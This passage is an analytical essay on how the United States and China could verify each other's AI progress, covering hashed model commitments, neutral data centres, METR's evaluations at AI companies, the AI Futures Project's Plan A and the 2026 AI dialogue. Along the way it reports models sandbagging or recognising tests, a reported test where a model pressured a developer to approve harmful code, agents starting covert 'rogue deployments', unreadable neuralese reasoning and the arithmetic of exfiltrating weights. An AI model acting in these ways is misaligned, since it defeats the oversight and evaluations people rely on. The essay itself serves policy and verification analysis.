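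They consider the method nearly solved in theory, at least for basic tests, and estimated in 2024 that hash matching would take one to four years to make practical. The weak point is again that the host controls the hardware. In 2024, Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time, and the company had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks.

### A data centre that neither side controls

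In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose holding the test in a neutral data centre that the two countries would jointly build, maintain and guard. The centre would run sensitive computations without letting either country see the other's data.

The host's own data centres would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix a piece of data without revealing it. The host would later send the encrypted data to the neutral centre. Computers there would check that it matched the commitment and then run the tests, including some that the tester had kept secret. If the host sent a weaker model than the one it had been running, the model would not match the commitment.

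Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, and the other uses new devices on the network connections to record commitments for all the traffic. The two countries could make these devices together in older chip factories, so neither would have to trust a new feature inside the other's most advanced chips. Using both methods would give some protection if one had a hidden flaw. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

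A neutral centre makes it harder for the host to tamper with the test. But it would put both countries' most valuable models in one building, where a single break-in could expose them all. The governments would also have to agree on where to put the centre and what would happen to it if one of them left the agreement.

Under either arrangement, the two sides need proof of different things.

| What needs proof | Who needs it | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
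|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one in use | Tester | Matching hashes or commitments | Another model may be running on chips that nobody monitors |
| The test ran as agreed | Both | Both approved the program, and the hardware ran nothing else | Someone may have tampered with the hardware |
| The weights did not leak | Host | Encryption, and a strict limit on what leaves | The test program may hide information in the results |
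| The questions did not leak | Tester | Encryption, and new questions for each test | The host may have found a flaw in the hardware |

The form of the result determines how much can leak. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about ten bits of information. A terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits, so a dishonest tester would need about 800 billion scores to smuggle them out. But ten bits are enough to reveal a smaller secret, such as how many layers the model has. A tester that received the model's full answers instead of a score could also use them to train its own model.

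The host therefore wants to inspect the test closely, but the tester wants to hide the questions so that the host can't prepare for them. Harack and colleagues propose developing the testing system openly while each state keeps parts of its tests secret. They also suggest "meta-evaluations", which would check that a secret test measures what the tester claims and has no hidden purpose. They accept that such checks may never be perfect.

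### What a score leaves out

A high score on secret questions is good evidence of ability, because a model can't easily score above its ability. A low score could mean that the model is weak, that the test brought out only part of its ability, or that the host has a better model. Tests can therefore set a lower limit on how advanced a rival is, but not the upper limit, which is what a frightened government mostly wants to know. American analysts had the same difficulty with photographs during the missile gap.

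The rival may have a stronger model that it hasn't released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of 15 July, includes an unreleased one called Model 2. Testers who examined only the public models would have missed it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies look for signs that a rival is using far more capable models than it has submitted for testing. Heavy use in the economy or the armed forces might be easy to spot. They warn that use in AI research and cyber operations may be hard to detect, and these uses would probably worry the state doing the testing most.

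A model's score also depends on how the tester uses it. A model that solves a hard programming task on 20 per cent of attempts would succeed 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if it got ten independent attempts and a program picked out any correct solution. Better instructions, extra tools or more time can also raise the score. Two governments would have to agree on all of these conditions, and one that wanted to look weak would argue for fewer attempts.

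Testers can sometimes bring out more of a model's ability by training it further or examining its internal workings. Scher and Thiergart note that these methods make it much harder to specify in advance which code the sealed hardware may run. They suggest that human inspectors in a secure data centre both sides trust might be more practical.

Developers can also make a model deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging, and a model may sandbag on its own if it recognises a test. Scher and Thiergart think sandbagging may be impossible to rule out for sufficiently advanced AI. Anthropic notes two related limits on its report's conclusions. Its models may have more hidden ability, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

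A test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows how hard such behaviour is to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model pressured a real software developer to approve harmful code during the test. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models had noticed they were being tested. If a company and a friendly government can't settle this, two rival governments would find it even harder.

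Tests also stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. According to a post by wunan on the web forum LessWrong, Anthropic has reported that all its tests of AI research ability were close to that point. Two models that score 97 and 99 per cent look almost equal, although one makes three times as many mistakes and the difference might be much larger on harder questions. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's proposals concludes that in 2026 AI was still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test it. A test that took governments a year to negotiate might be obsolete by the time they used it. They could avoid some of this delay by agreeing on the testing procedure and letting each side write its own questions.

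### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Even a perfect test shows only what a model can do on the day of the test. A rival would also want to know how much AI is speeding up the project's research.

Companies can ask their staff how much more productive AI makes them. According to wunan's post, the heaviest users of AI at Anthropic estimated that it multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of more than three. But people are poor judges of this. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their effect.

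Counting code is more objective but not much more informative. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what a rise in code output implies about research, and an example from the discussion of his model shows the problem. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and each piece of code needs as much other work as before. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could only double their output. If a company's code output more than doubles, its researchers must be using code differently. They may be trying many more ideas, most of which they would not have thought worth the effort before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

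A third approach is to measure how quickly the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months. At that rate, a year brings about 23 months of progress at the old pace.

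The result is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Over a year, the lowest figure would mean 13 months of progress at the old pace and the highest would mean 35. A government might see no reason to respond to 13 months of progress but treat 35 as an emergency.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. If that estimate is right and the effects of AI and other causes are additive, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

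Growth in scores on a common set of tests, adjusted for compute, is probably the best of these measures because it reflects the results of research rather than the effort. But analysts need several models, released over many months, to see a change in the rate. For earlier warning, governments could ask what share of a laboratory's experiments AI systems choose and run without human involvement. A single percentage would reveal little about the laboratory's methods. But inspectors would need access to internal logs to check the figure, and it would count all experiments equally even though some matter far more than others.

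### What METR could and could not see

METR's work with American AI companies is the closest thing to a working trial of outside verification. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The risk report concluded that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge. METR wrote a private report on each company and a public one on all four, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised it on the project.

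Four direct competitors let the same outsider test models that they would not have shown one another, which is encouraging for the idea of a neutral evaluator. However, all four are American companies that can sue over a broken confidentiality agreement, and governments have no comparable protection against each other.

METR's access has varied a good deal from one project to the next.

| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | Limits |
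|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, on four companies | The most capable internal models, and some non-public information on how the companies used them | The detailed company reports are private |
| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | No other evidence; Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, 5 November | Performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and surveys; about 15 interviews | No unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

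In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples missing from the public version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They checked the company's argument but could not check the underlying facts.

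The November assessment was more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on that information, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Even with access to the redacted evidence, researchers from both organisations remained very uncertain about how to interpret it.

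METR's access exposed at least one important difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought that the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold. A rival government that relied on the public statement would have been falsely reassured, although the statement was not clearly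 false.

Anthropic wanted to pass these reviews to show the public that it was acting responsibly, but a state might agree to tests mainly to mislead its rival. Scher and Thiergart stress that current outside evaluations rely almost entirely on trusting developers not to act as adversaries. METR's experience is therefore better evidence of how much evaluators can learn from a cooperative host than of how well they would detect a dishonest one.

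### Inspectors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would examine how companies train models as well as the finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down, and comparing the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. By October six employees of the evaluator METR were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

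Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own its shares. Gyges argues that METR is still too close to the industry. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also withdraw any power METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

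A Chinese inspector would have little reason to go easy on an American laboratory and a strong incentive to take its methods home. Even from a report by a friendly American non-profit, Anthropic redacted information that could help other developers. A rival state's inspector would work for a government whose own developers could use that information. The laboratory could stop inspectors from copying files, but a useful idea for training a model may be simple enough to remember.

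Arms control has a precedent for resident inspectors, though their access was much narrower. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of certain ranges. For 13 years it let up to 30 American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a legal missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one. Inspectors checked departing vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile and could X-ray the missile canisters, but they had no right to wander through the production halls.

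Inspectors could monitor missiles from the gate, because a missile had to leave through it. But a developer can send an AI model out over a cable or run it inside the data centre. Inspectors at the data centre's gate could count the chips going in, and MIRI suggests inspections like those under the nuclear START treaty to count chips and check them for tampering. To judge what the models can do, inspectors would have to watch the tests or run their own, and they would need to see some of the research to judge how fast it was moving.

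Governments have other reasons to resist inspections. Intelligence agencies and armed forces use some of the same models and data centres, and inspectors might learn what they use them for. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, which would make later inspections easier to accept. An inspector who knew a laboratory's routines could also help plan sabotage. Cost would be a minor objection by comparison, because ten companies would need about 25 full-time inspectors at the staffing level of METR's November assessment.

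Scher and Thiergart suggest two ways to limit the information inspectors take home. Inspectors could live on site with restricted communication with their own country, or they could come from a neutral party. They could then watch a test alongside the laboratory's researchers and report only whether the result was genuine. But a government trusts its own inspectors most, and its rival would least want to admit them. Argentina and Brazil accepted each other's inspectors through ABACC, in plants where measuring the uranium revealed little about the machines. If the United States and China chose neutral inspectors instead, each would have to act on a judgement without seeing the evidence behind it, as readers of METR's November assessment had to.

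## Opening all frontier AI research to the rival

The United States and China could avoid relying on an inspector's unexplained judgement by publishing the evidence. The AI Futures Project proposes this in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it released in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. Both countries would do nearly all their advanced AI research in the open, where the rival government, competing companies and the public could read the code and follow the experiments. The group calls this "total research transparency", and the idea resembles Niels Bohr's open world.

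### Separating the openness from the slowdown

Plan A would also restrict AI development. Its main aim, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, is to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, both governments would cap the abilities of new models and raise the cap together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts.

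Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, described four principles behind Plan A in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026): buy time, make research transparent, spread AI widely and keep the progress reversible. To keep it reversible, new data centres would have kill switches that either government could use if the deal collapsed. By August he had raised his estimate of the chance that governments would adopt the plan from 15 to 18 per cent, according to Lawfare.

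Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, quotes Plan A's own summary in Planned Obsolescence: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." If one side then disliked something, the two would talk and "perhaps agree to ban it". Two governments could in principle agree only to the first part, which would be an extreme form of verification without restriction. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, who thinks that verification and very strong transparency would be enough "to go pretty far". Greenblatt was defending partial versions of Plan A, and did not say how far openness would go if neither country slowed down.

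One episode in the scenario shows how countries might observe each other's research first and ban some of it later. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model gain new abilities while in use. Researchers around the world notice at once. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators fear it would make pre-release testing pointless. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

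The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half an agreement, because the two sides would share information but have no procedure for deciding what to do about it. The outcome would then depend on bargaining power. Kokotajlo replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one. He has a point, since today the American government might learn of such a result only after a model was released. But if the two countries had agreed only on openness and Xi had refused, the Chinese company could have carried on. American companies would also have had the method and a strong reason to use it.

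### Inside the open data centres

Plan A would divide AI computing between two kinds of data centre. Research centres would handle experiments and training runs. Each would be a campus where several companies ran their own buildings. American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would make sure the companies recorded everything they did. The records would go into three databases.

| Database | What it holds | Who can read it |
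|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Model weights, the numbers a model produces as it works, some training data and some settings | Nobody, including the company's own staff |
| Transparent internal | Code, prompts, the AI systems' written reasoning and all other records | Researchers on the campus directly, and outsiders on request |
| Public | Everything that enters or leaves the campus, including outsiders' questions and the answers | Everyone |

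Suppose a Chinese official wanted to know how an American company was training its next model. The official could ask an AI system on the campus to search the internal database and write a report. To send the report out, the official would bid in the campus's auction for space on the outgoing connection. A copy would go into the public database, so American readers would see both the question and the answer. Anyone could also rent computing power on the campus and run experiments on a half-trained model, with the same access as the company's researchers.

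Inference centres would run finished models for customers. They would accept any request but send out only output that monitors had confirmed came from an approved model. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that limiting the connections between chips would make these centres extremely inefficient for training. AI systems that do AI research would have to run in the research centres, under closer control.

Customers are supposed to keep their privacy, and Kokotajlo said that monitors would watch ordinary use no more than companies do today. *Is It Actually a Deal?* disagrees, because governments would have physical access to the traffic. It says Plan A would let the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide run without recording what customers asked, while up to 100 billion would have no such protection. Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work if a much larger share were private. A deal limited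 to research would raise the same privacy problem, because each government would need to know that the other's inference centres were not hiding research.

### How long stolen weights would take to leave

Publishing the weights would hand every rival a finished model, so Plan A keeps them secret. It limits data leaving a research centre to about 1 megabyte a second. A thief who controlled the whole connection would need

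time = size of the weights ÷ 1 megabyte a second.

At 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy out a 2-terabyte model and about 116 days for a 10-terabyte one. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts the weights of leading models at hundreds of gigabytes or more, and the thief could copy out 500 gigabytes in under six days. Rounding the weights would also shorten the theft by making the file smaller, though it would make the model somewhat less capable.

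Astral Codex Ten writes that stealing weights over the network would take decades. At the full rate, only a model larger than about 600 terabytes would take that long. The claim is more plausible if the thief has to hide the weights in ordinary traffic. If only 1 per cent of the outgoing data could safely carry them, 10 terabytes would take about 32 years and 2 terabytes about six.

The limit therefore mainly gives security staff time to notice a theft. A thief would have to outbid everyone else to fill the connection for 23 days, and the public database would hold a copy of the traffic. Staff could cut the connection as soon as they became suspicious. But the weights would also have to travel to the inference centres over a much faster connection, where the limit would not protect them.

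It would not protect methods either. A 100-megabyte program could leave in under two minutes, and a ten-page description of a new training technique in a fraction of a second. The authors accept this and expect almost all algorithms to become public immediately.

### Four ways to share research

Three alternatives to total transparency are filtered transparency, algorithmic security, and "shut it all down". Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site but can go home, and American and Chinese auditors working with them send out reports that both governments have approved. Algorithmic security would keep researchers and auditors on site for long periods, with almost no outside contact. "Shut it all down" would ban AI research that needs large amounts of compute, so it would restrict research rather than share it.

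The table gives estimates of how much would leak to covert projects. The first column comes from the group's work on transparency, and a co-author of Plan A added the other two in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*.

| Option | Algorithms leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 24% | 40% |
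| Algorithmic security | 14% | 7% | 0% |
| Shut it all down | No new ones to leak | Not estimated | Not estimated |

The paper describes its figures for algorithms as very rough and notes that its authors are not security experts. Even total transparency leaks only two-thirds of the progress, because some of it consists of huge training datasets that a covert project can't easily reproduce from a description. Filtered transparency leaks nearly half because researchers remember what they learn.

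The figures for total progress assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from the compute that goes into a model's weights:

total leaked = ½ × share of algorithms leaked + ½ × share of weights leaked.

The co-author assumes that 10 per cent of the weights leak under total transparency and 1 per cent under filtered transparency. For total transparency, this gives ½ × 67 + ½ × 10, or about 38 per cent. The choice between the two is therefore whether to let covert projects have another 14 per cent of total progress so that the public can see 90 per cent of the safety-relevant information instead of 40.

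Two governments that only wanted to check on each other would not need to make that trade, because each of the first three options would let both see how the other used its declared chips. The paper favors full publication mainly because it would help regulation.

### Why they fear bad rules more than covert projects

Under Plan A, officials would have to decide which abilities were too dangerous, which training methods to ban and when a company's safety argument was good enough. If research stayed secret, the only experts with the latest information would work for the companies being regulated. Sharing the evidence with competitors would help, although the whole industry might still resist a rule that hurt every company. Publishing the research would also let academics and independent researchers look for mistakes, and let courts judge whether a regulator had treated companies fairly.

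The authors think covert projects would be too small to do as much harm. They estimate that a well-run Chinese one could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that research with a tenth of the compute goes about a third as fast. A covert project with a two-hundredth of an open project's compute would then go about a twelfth as fast if it had to make its own discoveries, but open publication would spare it many of them. The co-author still puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the others to respond, at around 20 per cent, and cites a 50 per cent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years.

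Plan A defends against leaked algorithms mainly by reducing how many new ones are developed. Regulators would steer companies towards improving models with more compute, which monitors can guard, rather than better methods, which anyone can copy. Two countries that adopted Plan A's openness without its slowdown would lose this defence.

The two countries would also have much less reason to publish everything if neither intended to regulate the other's research, since better-informed regulation would matter only at home. A government that wanted only reassurance might get most of it from auditors under filtered transparency, while keeping more of its methods secret.

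### Taking away the reward for secrecy

Companies now compete partly through methods that their competitors don't have. Suppose a method costs $120 million to develop and earns an extra $30 million a month until competitors copy it. If copying takes a year, the developer makes a profit of $240 million. If competitors can read the code at once and adopt the method within a month, the developer loses $90 million and would have done better to wait for another company to pay for the research.

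The paper's example is "neuralese", meaning reasoning that a model does in internal numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in text because it helps people notice when a model is planning something harmful. Yet each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a competitor does so first. In an open system, every company could see that the others weren't pursuing it. A company that tried it anyway would make its models harder to monitor and would immediately have to share any advantage it gained.

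This incentive would probably weaken but not disappear. An Alignment Forum commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* points out that the first company to use a method still gets a head start. The plan's co-author concedes that many researchers would pursue discoveries for their own sake, and that companies would still gain from anything that made the whole industry larger. Governments might be even less affected than companies, because they can fund research that makes no profit.

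Developers would also have less incentive to do safety research, since competitors could use it for free. The co-author suggests large public subsidies, or temporary patents that would let the inventor of a safety technique release a more capable model than its competitors.

### Cotra's support and reservations

Cotra supports total transparency partly because of METR's experience writing its report on risks at four AI companies. Her team had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk of losing control of AI. It could ask whether a model used neuralese, but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of how the company trained its models. Company lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers. A friend of hers compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked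 door.

For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. During one exercise inside a company, an employee had to avoid revealing anything to his own manager for three weeks. When METR could talk to more experts, those experts raised considerations the small group had missed. Cotra argues that open research would let outsiders follow up on things nobody had thought to ask about. They could also check compliance with a rule simply by looking, and employees of competing companies would be especially good at spotting violations.

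She still calls total transparency "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system in which outside auditors see more than they do now. Her experience is good evidence that selective access slows outsiders down. But it comes from American companies that had agreed to take part, so it is weaker evidence of whether a rival government would record its most sensitive research honestly.

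### Who gives up what

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies were about six months ahead of Chinese ones. Open research would remove the part of that lead that comes from better methods. Suppose the United States trains with 10 units of compute and methods 1.5 times as efficient as China's, while China has 3 units. The United States then leads 15 to 3 in effective compute, or five to one. If China adopts the American methods, its total rises to 4.5 and the American lead falls to about three to one. The United States keeps its advantage in chips, at least until China builds or buys more.

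In return, Washington would learn more from counting chips. If both countries used the same published methods, the count would show roughly which was ahead. Unpublished training data would leave some doubt.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that Washington would accept such an exchange. He argues that the concessions that would attract China, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones American politicians would be least willing to make. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better monitoring can't resolve this, because the two sides disagree about who should benefit.

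China might refuse too. Friedman thinks its leaders could understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker systems under their own control to an arrangement that exposed military research and loosened the Communist Party's grip. *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a confident, rising China may not believe that a lead of a few months threatens it. Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken the argument for a deal, but said the United States would be more interested in one if China were catching up. By that reasoning, whichever country has less advanced research to reveal will want openness more.

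Companies would lose as well. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that forced publication would weaken property rights and commercial incentives. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that this would dramatically cut AI companies' profits compared with an unrestricted race. One of the plan's co-authors thinks the companies might have a legal claim to compensation. One compromise would be to make companies publish their methods as patents. They could then charge competitors for a time, but a covert project would read the patents and pay nothing.

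Not everyone in the industry objects. Zvi quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who disagrees with parts of Plan A but says he loves its push for more transparency and wider access.

### Safety research for show, and methods nobody can recall

Publication may also change what researchers are willing to investigate. If a company had to publish every test in which its model lied or tried to escape, it might run fewer tests for such behavior and more that were likely to make it look good. The AI Futures Project admits that its plan could encourage this "safety theater". Under filtered transparency, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see embarrassing results, so a company would have less reason to avoid them. With open records, though, outsiders could at least see which tests a company had never run, and rent time on the campus to run them.

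Dangerous methods are a harder problem. Anyone can already download the weights of many capable models, and the commenter on the Alignment Forum warns that newly published techniques could make those models dangerous. Another commenter there notes that governments could not undo total transparency if it proved to be a mistake. They could disconnect a data centre, but people around the world would already have copies of the code.

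A critic responding to the AI Futures Project's launch post proposes nearly the opposite. He would let only researchers with security clearance learn about advanced methods, and station Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. He argues that free publication has driven most progress in AI, so secrecy would slow it. His main example is the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

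Another participant found a weakness in this proposal. If researchers discovered how to run superintelligence on modest hardware, both governments would know the method and could use it in secret, and neither could be sure that the other was abstaining. Publishing the research instead would give the method to everyone else as well. No arrangement for sharing research works well after such a discovery, because large data centres would no longer be necessary and the remaining evidence would be too easy to hide.

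### Evidence that people explain away

Open records don't ensure that anyone will act on them. The AI Futures Project describes several ways its own plan might fail, and in many of them the monitoring works. For example, regulators might defer to the companies they oversee, or officials might approve a safety argument because they want the project to succeed. In one case, a leader pushes ahead and dares the rest of the world to stop him.

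Publication makes this harder to do quietly, since independent experts can challenge an official who ignores a warning, but it also gives that official more experts to choose from. In the continual-learning episode, American and Chinese regulators read the same results and reached opposite conclusions. A government that suspected its rival of seeking dominance might treat an ambiguous experiment as proof, as the American Air Force's intelligence chief did when he took Khrushchev's bluster as a sign that he had more missiles.

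### Would openness alone speed up the race?

Opening all frontier AI research to the rival would probably speed up both countries' progress, at least at first. As soon as both opened their records, each would get every useful method the other had kept secret. After that, neither would need to repeat the other's work. Suppose each country makes ten improvements a year and four of them are the same. Together they make 16 different ones, so if they share everything, both advance 60 per cent faster than before.

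Sharing would also weaken the reward for discoveries, which would tend to slow progress. With the same proportion of overlap, both countries' research would have to fall by more than 37.5 per cent before sharing made their progress slower than it was when they worked alone. Companies might cut back that much if competitors could copy everything within weeks. Governments that feared each other could make up the difference with public money.

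Opening all research would also narrow the gap in AI capability between the two countries, whereas most forms of verification only let rivals measure it. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a three-month lead meant a 40 per cent risk of disaster when full precautions took ten months and enmity was 0.5. If openness cut the lead to one month, the risk would rise to 80 per cent.

Openness would make a slowdown easier if the two governments later wanted one. Each could see within hours that the other had stopped a training run, and Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that very fast detection can help competitors stop together. Plan A relies on this when it lets governments discuss bans after seeing the research. But before any ban, both countries would be working with the best methods either had developed, and they might not agree on what to stop.

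Governments could reduce this risk by opening up in stages. Friedman suggests starting with advance notifications, limited access to declared civilian data centres and shared tests for particular catastrophic abilities. These steps would reveal much less about methods than publishing all research. A government could also suspend them if relations worsened, whereas it could not take back what it had published.

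## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. This is a smaller start than Friedman suggests. Neither country has publicly promised to tell the other how far its projects have advanced, and they have announced no way to check what they do tell each other.

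### From Beijing to Washington

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May says that he and Xi Jinping agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Officials from the two countries had met once before on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024. The leaders signed nothing on AI in Beijing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

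An optimistic commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists run from Stanford University, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

In July, former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing could easily read that argument as a plan to collect intelligence, which is how Khrushchev read Open Skies.

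The two governments held their first AI dialogue under the new arrangement in September, during their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they would meet again in Shenzhen in November. He wanted an emergency line and a shared understanding of major risks such as runaway AI agents, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) in Sing Tao (星島日報). Attaching the AI dialogue to the trade talks gives it a regular schedule, but also makes it vulnerable to disputes over tariffs and chips, since either government could cancel a meeting on one subject to protest about the other.

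Trump lowered expectations on 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. A day later the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel. That announcement is compatible with Trump's remarks because neither measure limits what anyone may build. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

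### The American and Chinese texts

Each government published its own version of the September agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ slightly. The last two rows of the table compare what each side said at or just after the Shenzhen meeting in November.

| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
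| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on "the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control |
| International rules | No global regulation that could stifle AI | Coordination to prevent security risks |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the channel is not limited to the vastly superhuman systems that researchers call superintelligence. The White House said both sides had agreed to use his term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither the Chinese government's English text nor *Urgent* (2026), the announcement from the state news agency Xinhua, used it.

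Neither text defines "incident", and that omission matters more than the name. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear how serious an event had to be, or what each side would tell the other. For example, it is unclear from the published wording whether a call would be required if an American laboratory lost control of an agent for an hour, or if a Chinese company discovered that someone had copied its model.

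### November in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

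Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies. They discussed AI, but it is unclear whether officials held the round of the dialogue promised for November. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks, but mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. Five days after the meeting, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next round as scheduled for November. Officials may have met privately, but neither government seems to have announced any results.

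The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC that day. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he said he and Xi thought it was good to have at least those, but "we didn't get into the definition". The phrase therefore describes a shared attitude more than an agreement.

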